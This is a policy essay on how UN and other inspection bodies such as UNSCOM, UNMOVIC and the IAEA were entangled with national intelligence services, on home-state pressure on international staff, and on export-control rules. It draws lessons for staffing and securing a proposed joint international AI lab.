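The Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear part. Few people outside national weapons programmes and intelligence services could recognize a disguised weapons plant, so UNSCOM had to borrow experts from both. Governments lent it most of its staff and kept paying their salaries, as the United Nations (2000) acknowledged in the plan for UNSCOM's successor.

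UNSCOM also borrowed much of its equipment. TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) describes how the US Air Force lent it a U-2 spy plane with a crew and the United States supplied satellite photographs. At least 40 other countries contributed, and many sent intelligence officers to join the inspection teams. One Russian on the teams was a senior KGB officer who had served in New York. Saddam Hussein's government complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and intelligence services did employ some of them. Iraq seems to have spied on the inspectors as well. UN officials suspected that Iraqi diplomats at the UN were reporting the teams' movements to their government, according to a Boston Globe article archived by Global Policy Forum.

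### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM approved

In 1995 Hussein Kamel, a general who had married into Saddam Hussein's family, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons. The units that moved the weapons also guarded Saddam, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone listening to those frequencies for information about hidden missiles would therefore also hear about Saddam's security.

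Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer on UNSCOM's staff, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners that inspectors could carry. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, approved the plan in 1996. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that inspectors recorded Iraqi radio traffic and delivered the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The recordings included warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming. The decoded versions came back too late to catch anyone, but UNSCOM learned a good deal from them about Iraq's methods.

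Ekeus said he told Security Council members in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. The UN side therefore knew about the problem and went ahead, probably because it had no other way to learn how Iraq was hiding things.

### The American takeover

By late 1997 Ekeus's successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, was worried about what would happen to inspectors if the Iraqis searched their backpacks. The British were also tired of going through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, nearly all of it useless. In March 1998 the United States took over the surveillance. At least one operative from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq with an UNSCOM team and hid automatic monitors, which sent their recordings by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA) in Maryland. Vest and Madsen (1999) thought the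 Special Collection Service, a joint unit of the CIA and the NSA, most likely ran the American surveillance.

The new arrangement made the inspectors safer but left UNSCOM with little control. The NSA's equipment recorded only the frequencies that interested the agency. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones, which Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. They also kept other material, including some that might help to destabilize Saddam's government. UNSCOM staff became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and inspect the raw intercepts. Such a visit may reassure people, but they can't tell from it what their hosts have left out.

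### Antennas in the camera system

On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported a separate operation that UNSCOM had not approved. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. According to the Post, they hid antennas in it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out two differences from the radio scanning: UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the information they collected had nothing to do with banned weapons. At least two other technicians whom the US government lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA, according to a summary of the Post's report in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

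Ritter alleged in a book due out that spring that a team including nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. He did not offer proof of all his claims, and a White House spokesman warned against accepting everything that former employees said.

| Activity | What UNSCOM knew | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners that inspectors carried, 1996–97 | Its chairman approved them | US and UN officials confirmed it |
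| Automatic NSA monitors, 1998 | Its leaders knew but could not see everything collected | US officials confirmed it and admitted keeping some material |
| Antennas in the camera system, from 1996 | Both chairmen denied knowing | Unnamed officials and documents cited by the Post |
| CIA role in the 1996 coup attempt, through an inspection team | Unclear | Ritter's claim |

### Three accounts of the same operation

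When Ritter resigned in August 1998, he mainly accused Washington of withholding crucial intelligence from UNSCOM, rather than of spying. He also said it had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the intelligence from the intercepts. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. He had married a Russian, and the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. The US government thus decided, on American security grounds, which UN employees could see intelligence collected in the commission's name.

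"Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!" Butler told reporters, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). His denial is easiest to defend if spying means collecting information for one government's purposes and Butler believed he was doing something else. It is much harder to reconcile with an arrangement under which the NSA chose what to share and kept the rest.

The American account changed within days. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, quoted officials who called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' work and denied any joint effort with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. The next day officials confirmed the monitoring in more detail. A White House aide told TIME that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq". The aide was partly right, because the Security Council had told the commission to find weapons that Iraq was determined to hide.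 But officials conceded to TIME that the recordings also held details on possible bombing targets, which they said had helped only moderately. Newspaper reports summarized by the Arms Control Association said the information had helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

### What finished UNSCOM

The revelations came after the inspections had stopped. UNSCOM pulled its staff out of Iraq just before the December strikes, and Iraq refused to let them return. Russia wanted the commission abolished, and China and France also favoured a gentler replacement. Clinton administration officials believed that people close to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had leaked the story to get rid of Butler, who clashed with Annan.

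Iraq's obstruction probably did more damage to UNSCOM than the spying did, but the scandal gave governments that already disliked the commission a respectable reason to abolish it and made it much harder for its supporters to defend. Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, wrote that UNSCOM had become the first international intelligence service of its kind and might be the last. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

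### UNMOVIC's rules

A UN panel had already recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who had led the IAEA and was UNMOVIC's first chairman, included the recommendation in UNMOVIC's organizational plan. The Security Council approved the plan in its *Letter dated 13 April 2000 from the President of the Security Council* (2000).

Under the plan, most staff would work for the UN, draw UN salaries and take no instructions from governments. UNMOVIC could afford this because it received a small share of the money from Iraq's supervised oil exports (United Nations' *UNMOVIC* describes the funding). It would also keep a roster of outside specialists, train them in advance, and put them on UN contracts when they joined a team. It could accept experts paid by their governments only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval.

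Blix also changed how the commission handled intelligence. Only the chairman and one office would receive it from governments. The office would judge whether it was useful and share sensitive items only with people the chairman named. The commission would give no intelligence in return. But staff could still ask governments for clarification and tell them what kind of information would help, and such requests can themselves reveal information. An inspector who asks the CIA about a particular warehouse, for example, reveals that the inspectors are interested in it.

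The plan also made UNMOVIC's own technical division responsible for installing and maintaining all its equipment. This rule gets less attention than the ban on passing out intelligence, but it best answers the allegation about the antennas. American technicians could have hidden something in the camera system because they both installed and maintained it.

The reforms meant losing experienced staff. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those still on government contracts had to compete for the new jobs. Blix wanted to keep some of them for their experience, according to the Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*. The reforms did not restore access by themselves, since Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until November 2002. The inspectors left less than four months later, just before the American-led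 invasion, so there is little evidence on how well the new rules worked. No comparable scandal emerged in that time.

### The IAEA's rules

Blix modelled UNMOVIC partly on the IAEA. In 2000 he said that the agency's safeguards department had 600 staff, all international civil servants and most of them long-serving (reported by International Information Programs, a US government news service). He thought this was partly why IAEA inspections had caused less confrontation than UNSCOM's. The IAEA also uses intelligence from governments, and Blix wanted it to check this against several sources because some of it is disinformation.

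The IAEA's standard inspection agreement requires it to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information, and to ask for no more than it needs. It may not share what it learns with other countries, except through its Board of Governors, whose 35 member states need some detail to judge whether a country is complying. The United States is on the board, so a country under inspection has to assume that Washington will read the reports. Reuters and the Associated Press also regularly quote confidential IAEA reports on Iran, sometimes on the day the agency circulates them.

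A state can also refuse a particular inspector. The director general proposes names, and if the state objects, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter goes to the board. This protects a country from inspectors it has reason to distrust, but it also lets the country remove capable ones. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, protested strongly, although the agreement allowed Iran to do this.

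These rules do not restrain an intelligence service that listens from outside. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, and Iranian diplomats, and was searching them for reasons to remove him. Officials who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing. An IAEA spokesman said the agency had always assumed that such eavesdropping took place. ElBaradei won a third term the following year, so the reported effort to remove him failed, but anyone who speaks frankly to the head of the agency now has reason to think that others may be listening.

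### Iran's accusations

In June 2025 Iran's intelligence ministry said it had obtained a secret Israeli archive. An Iranian news agency, whose report TASS relayed, cited an intelligence source who claimed the archive showed that the IAEA had given Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. The documents that Iran published prove much less. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration*, they include a request for an "immediate meeting" between Grossi and Israel's representative to the agency in May 2016. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, not an IAEA employee, and ambassadors routinely meet one another. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper and so not a neutral source, also found no proof in the files and noted that some were public records. The IAEA made no immediate comment.

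The agency had already made its own accusation on 31 May, when it told its members it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had obtained highly confidential IAEA documents. Grossi called Iran's action a bad step that went against the spirit of cooperation (NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*). The better supported of that spring's two allegations about leaked papers is therefore that Iran, the country under inspection, spied on the inspectors.

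The war that followed gave Iran a much stronger grievance. Israel began bombing on 13 June, the day after the IAEA's board censured Iran, and American aircraft later struck nuclear sites as well. On 28 June the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament announced a ban on Grossi and the agency's cameras, and said Iran had found sensitive data about its facilities in the Israeli documents (Eghtesad Online's *Iran bars Grossi, IAEA cameras from nuclear sites* (2025)). Days later Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency (Stockdale's *Iran orders suspension of cooperation with UN nuclear agency* (2025)). Any inspection now needed approval from the country's Supreme National Security Council. At first the agency said only that it was waiting for official information (The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025)). Its inspectors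 left on 4 July. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* says Iran expelled them.

A senior Iranian member of parliament said that UN nuclear inspectors had hidden microchips in their shoes, according to Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025). No public evidence supports the claim.

By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. The IAEA could not account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, which it should normally check every month. Iran's latest argument against inspections was that the United States, as a board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that nobody could guarantee it would not use the information for further attacks (statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran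 at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States had made this fear more believable by offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and scientists (Al-Monitor's *US offers $20 mn reward for info on 'Iran's nuclear program'* (2026)).

A few days before Iran's statement, the IAEA had told its members that it was ready to resume inspections at short notice, and had encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back (Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). In October Grossi had told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to give access. He was right about the law, but the legal obligation doesn't resolve Iran's fear about where the data might go. Iran also has an obvious interest in hiding its remaining uranium, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributes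 to its refusal. The bombing and the threat of more would probably have kept inspectors out even if Iran had not raised concerns about spying.

### What an AI lab could borrow

American intelligence services used UNSCOM because its inspectors could enter places they could not. Inspectors with a right to enter a joint lab's secure areas would attract its members' intelligence services for the same reason. Each member would also sometimes worry, as Iran has, about who gets the inspectors' notes, and a member with something to hide could accuse the inspectors of spying to keep them out.

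UNMOVIC's staffing rules may suit an AI lab better than they suited UNMOVIC. In the 1990s the people who understood biological weapons mostly worked for governments, which could refuse to lend them. AI expertise is mainly in companies, so a lab that paid competitive salaries could hire many of its experts directly. It could still use a roster for skills it needs only occasionally, such as taking apart suspect hardware. A roster would work less well for researchers who run large training jobs, because that work takes months of continuous involvement. Some knowledge exists only inside governments, including classified information on weapons that a model might help someone build. When the lab needs that knowledge, it could follow Blix's exception and accept a government expert for a fixed period, with its director's approval and no access to the weights. Hiring people directly doesn't guarantee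 their loyalty to the lab, and their home state may still have legal power over them.

A lab would find it harder to copy UNMOVIC's practice of receiving intelligence without giving any back. Its security office could accept one member's warning about an employee and send nothing in return. But UNMOVIC did not belong to the agencies that supplied its intelligence, while members would own the lab and expect reports on their property. The IAEA's board shows the risk of sending such reports to every government. The lab could give its board only conclusions and keep the underlying records with its own staff, but members would then have to trust the staff's judgement.

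UNMOVIC's rule on equipment would be easier to copy. A lab could refuse to let any member's technicians install or service cameras, network hardware or inspection tools alone, and could keep every device an inspector brings in. According to TIME, UNSCOM's inspectors took the NSA's monitors out in their luggage when they left Iraq in December 1998, because officials wanted to be sure the Iraqis would never find them. That also left no hardware in Iraq for an independent investigator to examine when the story came out the following month.

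## Staff of international organizations and the laws of their home states

UNMOVIC hired its own inspectors so that they would answer to the UN and not to the governments that had previously lent them. This follows a rule that dates from the UN's founding. Under Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government", and member states promise not to try to influence them. Staff also take an oath. In Global Issues' *UN Staff Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (2026), former assistant secretary-general Samir Sanbar recalled promising to work with only the UN's interests in view. Employees can keep this promise fairly easily if their governments don't try to influence them, but governments have often done so despite the Charter.

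### What immunity covers

Under the United Nations (1946) convention on privileges and immunities, national courts can't try UN staff for what they say, write or do in their official capacity. Staff are also exempt from tax on their UN salaries and from national service. Only the most senior officials get the full immunity of diplomats. A United Nations committee report from 1946 records that the American delegate objected to the tax and national service exemptions for Americans, so from the start the protection had gaps for staff dealing with their own government.

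The immunity of UN employees covers official acts, which do not include spying. In 1978 the FBI arrested three Soviet citizens in New Jersey for buying naval secrets. One was an attaché at the Soviet mission, who had diplomatic immunity and went home. The other two, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, worked for the UN, and an American court sentenced them to 50 years in prison before the two governments arranged an exchange. The same kind of immunity would therefore not stop a host state from prosecuting an employee who stole a joint lab's weights.

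Under Section 20 of the convention, immunity exists for the UN's benefit, not the employee's. The secretary-general has a duty to waive an employee's immunity when it would impede justice and the UN's interests don't require it. Only the Security Council can waive the secretary-general's immunity. If a joint lab copied these rules, its director would decide whether to waive staff immunity, and its board of governments would decide whether to waive the director's. The director might therefore hesitate to protect an employee against a member government whose vote could matter later.

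An employee's immunity is weakest in their home state. In the 1980s Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, was writing a report for a UN human rights body when his government stopped letting him travel to Geneva. The International Court of Justice advised in December 1989 that the convention on UN privileges and immunities protected him. Romania had still not let him travel when a revolution brought down its government days later.

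### American loyalty screening

The United States was the first large member to test Article 100. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a New York grand jury searched for American Communists at the UN. Some employees refused to answer questions, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed many of them. In January 1953 President Truman ordered investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or applied for jobs there. Later that year President Eisenhower created the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board to judge the results.

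The board only sent opinions to the heads of organizations, who were formally free to ignore them. But the United States paid about a third of the UN's budget, and Lie had let the FBI work inside the headquarters building until his successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, removed it.

Peter Duberg, an American at UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency in Paris, refused to cooperate with the board in 1954. UNESCO had told staff with expiring contracts that it would renew them if they met its standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, UNESCO refused to renew Duberg's contract and stood by that decision after its appeals board advised against it. The director-general, also an American, thought Duberg's refusal to answer was inconsistent with the integrity UNESCO required. The law report of *Duberg v. UNESCO* (1958) lists a "duty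 to dispel suspicion" among the issues in the case.

The administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff disputes for several agencies, ruled for Duberg in April 1955. It held that a director-general may end contracts only in the organization's interest, not to carry out a member government's policy. Three other Americans at UNESCO won similar cases. UNESCO's board disputed the tribunal's authority, but the International Court of Justice (1956) upheld it.

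The UN's tribunal ruled in 1953 for 11 of the employees Lie had dismissed. It ordered four of them reinstated, but Hammarskjöld refused, so they received money instead. The tribunals upheld the principle, but too late to save the jobs. The UN Charter did not stop the screening, which continued until American courts found in the 1980s that it violated American citizens' constitutional right to free speech.

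### Soviet and Chinese staff on loan

Nearly all Soviet employees of the UN were on secondment from their government. They served for a few years and went home to careers that depended on the state's approval. Many reportedly had to hand over part of their UN pay. A US Senate committee estimated in 1985 that about a quarter of the Soviet staff in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. The estimate came from a rival government, but the secondment system would have made such placements easy.

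Vladimir Yakimetz joined the UN in New York on secondment in 1977 as a Russian translator, and later worked in programme planning. In February 1983 he asked the United States for asylum and resigned from Soviet service. The UN put him on paid leave and barred him from its premises. His supervisors had rated his work highly, but the secretary-general let his contract expire that December. The UN held that a secondment was based on an agreement between the employee, the organization and the Soviet government, so it could not extend Yakimetz's without Soviet consent.

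This had a legal basis in *Higgins*, a 1964 case that, according to a United Nations digest of tribunal decisions, held that the organizations involved cannot change the terms of a secondment entirely at their own discretion. In 1984 the UN tribunal rejected Yakimetz's claim, with one member dissenting, and the International Court of Justice let the decision stand in 1987. Duberg and Yakimetz had both displeased their governments and had contracts that were about to end, but Duberg won, largely because UNESCO had hired him directly.

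China also seconded its UN staff. In 1990 the tribunal ruled in favor of three Chinese employees, Qiu, Zhou and Yao, after finding that they had not been genuinely seconded. Under these rulings, a government keeps a say over an employee if the secondment was properly documented. The same rule would probably apply to a joint lab that accepted seconded researchers, unless the lab's founding treaty excluded it.

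### The president of Interpol

Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol and a vice-minister of public security in China. He was an elected officer, not an employee, but Interpol's constitution required him to represent the organization rather than his country. In September 2018 he flew from France to China and disappeared. His wife, who had stayed in Lyon, reported him missing. On 7 October China announced that he was under investigation, and Interpol received his resignation the same day.

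Interpol asked China for clarification, then accepted the resignation. Its secretary general said the rules left it no other choice. A Chinese court sentenced Meng to 13 and a half years in prison in January 2020 for taking bribes. His wife called the case political persecution, and France gave her asylum.

Nobody has shown that China detained Meng over anything he did at Interpol. He may have been corrupt, or on the losing side of a dispute within the Communist Party. But his post gave him no protection once he was home, and other Chinese officials in international bodies almost certainly noticed.

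### Laws that oblige people to help

| Law | Whom it obliges | Does it follow nationals abroad? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | Citizens and organizations | Probably | In force; last revised in April 2018 |
| Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Communications service providers | No | Lapsed in June 2026; existing orders run until March 2027 |
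| UK Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Telecommunications operators, including some outside Britain | No | In force; amended in 2024 |

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens and organizations to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" (translation from Tanner 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Tanner reads the law as a move from defence to offence, because earlier laws mostly required people to prevent spying, while this one obliges them to take part. The law doesn't define intelligence work or give anyone an explicit right to refuse, and it punishes "obstruction" without specifying whether refusing counts.

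The law firm Mannheimer Swartling thinks the duty to assist under China's National Intelligence Law could apply to Chinese citizens overseas, including those who work for foreign companies. Its *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) notes that China's Cyber Security Law applies only within Chinese territory, while the intelligence law has no such limit. The firm worked from an English translation and general principles of international law, so its analysis is not evidence of how Chinese courts or agencies apply the law. A summary by a US counterintelligence agency, NCSC (2023), is more cautious and warns that the law may force Chinese nationals employed locally by American companies to assist.

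The Chinese government prefers a narrower reading of the National Intelligence Law. It points out that Article 7 asks for help only "according to law", and that Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and lawful interests. In 2019 Premier Li Keqiang said that China did not and would not ask its companies to spy on other countries. Readers also disagree about why the final text dropped the word "enterprises", which an earlier version had included among those who had to help. Tanner took this as a concession to business, while Mannheimer Swartling thought the drafters had chosen a term that covers everyone.

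Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a briefing from Sweden's national centre on China, probably offers the most useful interpretation of the law for a lab. Carlsson agrees that the law covers citizens abroad, but argues that it changed little in practice because people in China could rarely refuse the security services before 2017 either. It matters more whether the state has leverage over someone, such as through relatives or property in China. If it has such leverage, repealing Article 7 would barely reduce the risk, and a researcher who gives up Chinese citizenship remains exposed. There is no sign of a repeal. China Justice Observer lists the 2018 revision as the latest, and the plans described in Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) don't mention the law.

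Section 702 lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States by compelling companies to hand them over, without a separate court order for each target. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* explains that the agencies may not target American citizens, permanent residents or companies. The law can require a provider's employees to help, but that duty comes from their jobs rather than their citizenship, so an American engineer at a lab in Geneva would not have it. Her Dutch colleague could be a target, though, if he used an American email service.

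Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. Existing orders and directives continue until they expire, and the surveillance court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives their expiry date as 17 March 2027. Some members of Congress want to renew the law before then in the annual defence bill (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Others will agree only if agencies need a warrant to search the data for information about Americans. Renewal in some form seems likely, since the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection (Michigan Public, 2026).

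If Congress doesn't renew it, American agencies will generally need a court order for each target and probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That might not protect a joint lab much, because American law counts an entity that foreign governments openly direct and control as a foreign power, and a lab run by several governments could qualify.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets a minister, with a judge's approval, order a telecommunications operator to build and keep the technical means to assist surveillance. The order can require the operator to remove encryption it applied itself, and the operator must normally keep the order secret. In the best-known example, which became public only through a leak, Apple reportedly received such an order in January 2025 concerning its encrypted backups. The next month it stopped offering the strongest version of that encryption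 to British users. A lab that sells online access to a model in Britain might also qualify as an operator, because the definition is broad. A lab could reduce its exposure to both the British and American laws by running its own email and storage, but this would help less with the Chinese law, which applies to people as well as companies.

### Why a contract of loyalty is not enough

These cases and laws support an argument against relying on an employee's promise:

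1. A home state can legally compel some of its nationals, or threaten their relatives, property and careers.
2. A lab can't take that power away. Immunity covers official acts and the organization can waive it, and it does little for an employee who has gone home or for parents who never left.
3. Breaking a contract of loyalty costs an employee, at most, the job and some money.
4. For some employees, the home state's threat will be worse than that.

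It follows that some employees would break the contract under pressure. Nobody has good figures on how many, because people who give in keep quiet, as do many who refuse. The risk also varies by home state. A Norwegian researcher at a joint lab has little to fear from their government, but Duberg risked his career and Meng lost his freedom.

China now has more direct means of putting such pressure on AI researchers. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that in September China introduced exit bans for citizens it considers a danger to industrial or technological security. Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission for even brief trips abroad, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Jeong (2026), a Korean account of the same report, notes that China has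 long restricted travel by university researchers and nuclear scientists. China says its new exit and entry rules protect national sovereignty, security and development interests, and analysts see the travel limits as a way to stop technology leaking abroad. The same permit system would also let China choose which researchers joined a joint lab and keep their families at home.

A contract is still useful because it gives the lab grounds to dismiss someone who takes instructions from a government, and gives employees something to cite when refusing a mild request.

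### Reducing the pressure

A ban on secondments would be the simplest remedy. It would have removed the Soviet veto over Yakimetz's contract, and it would deny member governments an official reason to keep in touch with "their" staff. But the lab would lose some government experts, and a state that controls exit permits could still decide who applied.

Longer contracts address the weakness that hurt Duberg and Yakimetz, whose organizations could remove them by not renewing their contracts. For this reason, Hammarskjöld wanted mostly career staff in the secretariat. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea, saying that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. He wanted to replace the secretary-general with three people, one from each political bloc, which would have let each bloc veto decisions without making the staff more independent. For an AI lab, the main drawback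 of permanent posts is that the field changes quickly, and even a ten-year contract may outlast the usefulness of someone's skills. A contract that long would also give a spy ten years inside the lab. A contract of five to seven years with a large payment at the end might be a reasonable compromise, provided that no member government had a say in renewals.

Pensions matter because a threat to someone's career is often also a threat to their retirement. In 1946 the UN wanted governments to preserve the pension rights of officials they lent to it. Preserving these rights made it easier to accept a UN post but left the home government in control of part of the official's pension. A joint lab would do better to buy out those rights and pay the pension itself, from a fund outside the employee's home country. It should also pay the pension to someone who resigns after refusing an instruction.

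A right of residence would help people whose visas depend on their jobs. A foreign employee of an international organization in New York usually has to leave the United States soon after the job ends, which is dangerous for someone who has just defied their home government and has no obvious place to go but home. Host states could promise permanent residence to staff and their immediate families after, say, two years, whether or not they stayed at the lab. This would give the host some of that leverage, since it could threaten to withdraw the permit, so it would be safer if several member states made the same offer. Even full citizenship does not always protect someone from their home state. Carlsson describes the case of Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen in Chinese custody who, according to China, had taken back his Chinese nationality.

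These measures help little when the threat is to parents or siblings at home. In those cases the lab needs to hear about the pressure early. Staff will stay silent if they expect a report to end their careers, so an employee who reports pressure should keep the same pay and move, at least temporarily, to work away from the weights. The SL5 draft already calls for employees in sensitive roles to report foreign contacts, but Article 7 of the Chinese law also requires citizens to keep secret any intelligence work they know of, so a Chinese researcher who told the lab about an approach might be committing a crime at home. The lab would have to keep such reports from its board, where the government in question has a seat. It would also need a routine reason for moving people between teams, so that a transfer doesn't suggest that the employee has reported pressure.

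### Excluding people by nationality

A simpler policy would be to refuse to hire nationals of the states most likely to pressure them. Suppose a lab has 1,000 good candidates, half of them from one such state. If one in 100 of that half would give in to pressure, compared with one in 500 of the others, the lab could expect five risky candidates in the first group and one in the second. Excluding the first group would remove five of the six risky candidates, but also 495 people who would not have given in. These rates are invented, but the loss of talent is realistic, because many leading AI researchers come originally from China.

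The policy would also miss many of the people it was meant to stop. If Carlsson is right that relatives matter more than passports, it would exclude a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Canada and admit a Canadian whose parents live in Shanghai. It would also do nothing about people who spy for ideology or money. Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Hall spied for the Soviet Union without being Soviet citizens.

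General suspicion is also unfair because it punishes people for what their government might do to them. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, says that Article 7 led China's targets to scrutinize Chinese citizens everywhere. The piece treats this as a setback for Beijing, but much of the harm falls on the citizens, who had no say in the law. People under general suspicion are also less likely to report an approach, which would deprive the lab of its best warning.

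The case for exclusion is strongest for the few jobs with direct access to the weights. A lab that needed only 20 custodians could reject everyone with close relatives in a state known for coercion and still fill the posts. It could apply that test to people of any nationality and offer those it rejected equally good research jobs. But if that state were a member of the lab, as China would be under Goldstein and Salib's plan, the test could leave one of the lab's owners with no custodians. That owner would have good reason to object, and the lab would probably have to accept some of its nationals and pair each with a custodian from another member.

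## The Space Station, ITER and CERN: export rules inside shared projects

Export law can apply inside a single building, so a joint lab might have to sort its staff by nationality even if it had refused to do so. Large international science projects have handled such laws in different ways. Partners in the International Space Station build separate modules and share mainly what they need to connect them. Members of ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, have a treaty on who may use which knowledge. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, publishes its results and keeps very little secret.

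### An export across a desk

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for dual-use (civilian and military) technology. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is an export, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

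Technology can be exported without leaving the room. According to SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from an American national laboratory, this can happen when a foreign colleague reads specifications, discusses the technology, or is trained on controlled equipment. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

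American citizens, green-card holders and refugees don't count as foreign persons. For everyone else, the licence requirement depends on nationality, which two sets of rules define differently. Under the dual-use rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, releasing controlled information to a foreign person is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under the State Department's arms rules, known as ITAR, it is an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Neither set restricts information that is already public, which is a large part of why open laboratories find it easier to comply.

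### One engineer, one document, one meeting

Laboratories follow these rules by using a technology control plan, which sets out who in a project may see which controlled items and data. Ohio University's *Technology Control Plan (TCP)* requires each plan to identify the controlled technology, the project's sponsors, and every participant by name and nationality. Each plan must also cover staff screening, physical and computer security, and what happens to the material after the project ends.

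Suppose a laboratory in Texas employs an engineer who was born in India, later became a Canadian citizen and has no green card. Her team has a 60-page report on a sensor, and chapter 5 explains how to manufacture it. The team will discuss the report at its weekly design review.

If the dual-use rules cover chapter 5, showing it to her is an export to Canada, which usually needs no licence, so she can stay for the whole meeting. If the arms rules cover it, showing it to her is an export to both India and Canada, and the laboratory needs approval first. Until then, under the plan, the laboratory might give her a copy without chapter 5, keep the full report in a folder she can't open, and put the chapter last on the agenda so that she can leave before the discussion. A named colleague would check the slides and record who stayed.

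Such a plan is much easier to enforce in a meeting than in casual conversation afterwards. Training slides from NNSA, the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons complex, quote Commerce Department guidance that informal technical exchanges with foreign colleagues are among the greatest risks of accidental violations.

The Pentagon has also used control plans to keep secrets from a company's own owners. DSS, the agency that then supervised defence contractors, required a plan from foreign-owned companies that it had cleared for secret work. The plan had to limit what foreign employees, foreign visitors and the foreign parent's businesses could learn. This is a precedent for an owner who accepts being kept from its company's secrets, but it relied on one government that approved each plan and could withdraw the clearance. In a joint AI lab, every member would be a foreign owner under the other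 members' laws.

### The Space Station: sharing what makes the parts fit

In January 1998 the United States, Canada, Japan, Russia and member states of the European Space Agency (ESA) signed the agreement that still governs the International Space Station. *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, sets out its terms on technical data. Each partner must hand over the data that it and the recipient agree it needs to share to meet its own responsibilities to the project. Data about interfaces, integration and safety normally carry no restrictions. A partner that has to supply detailed design or manufacturing data can mark them as protected.

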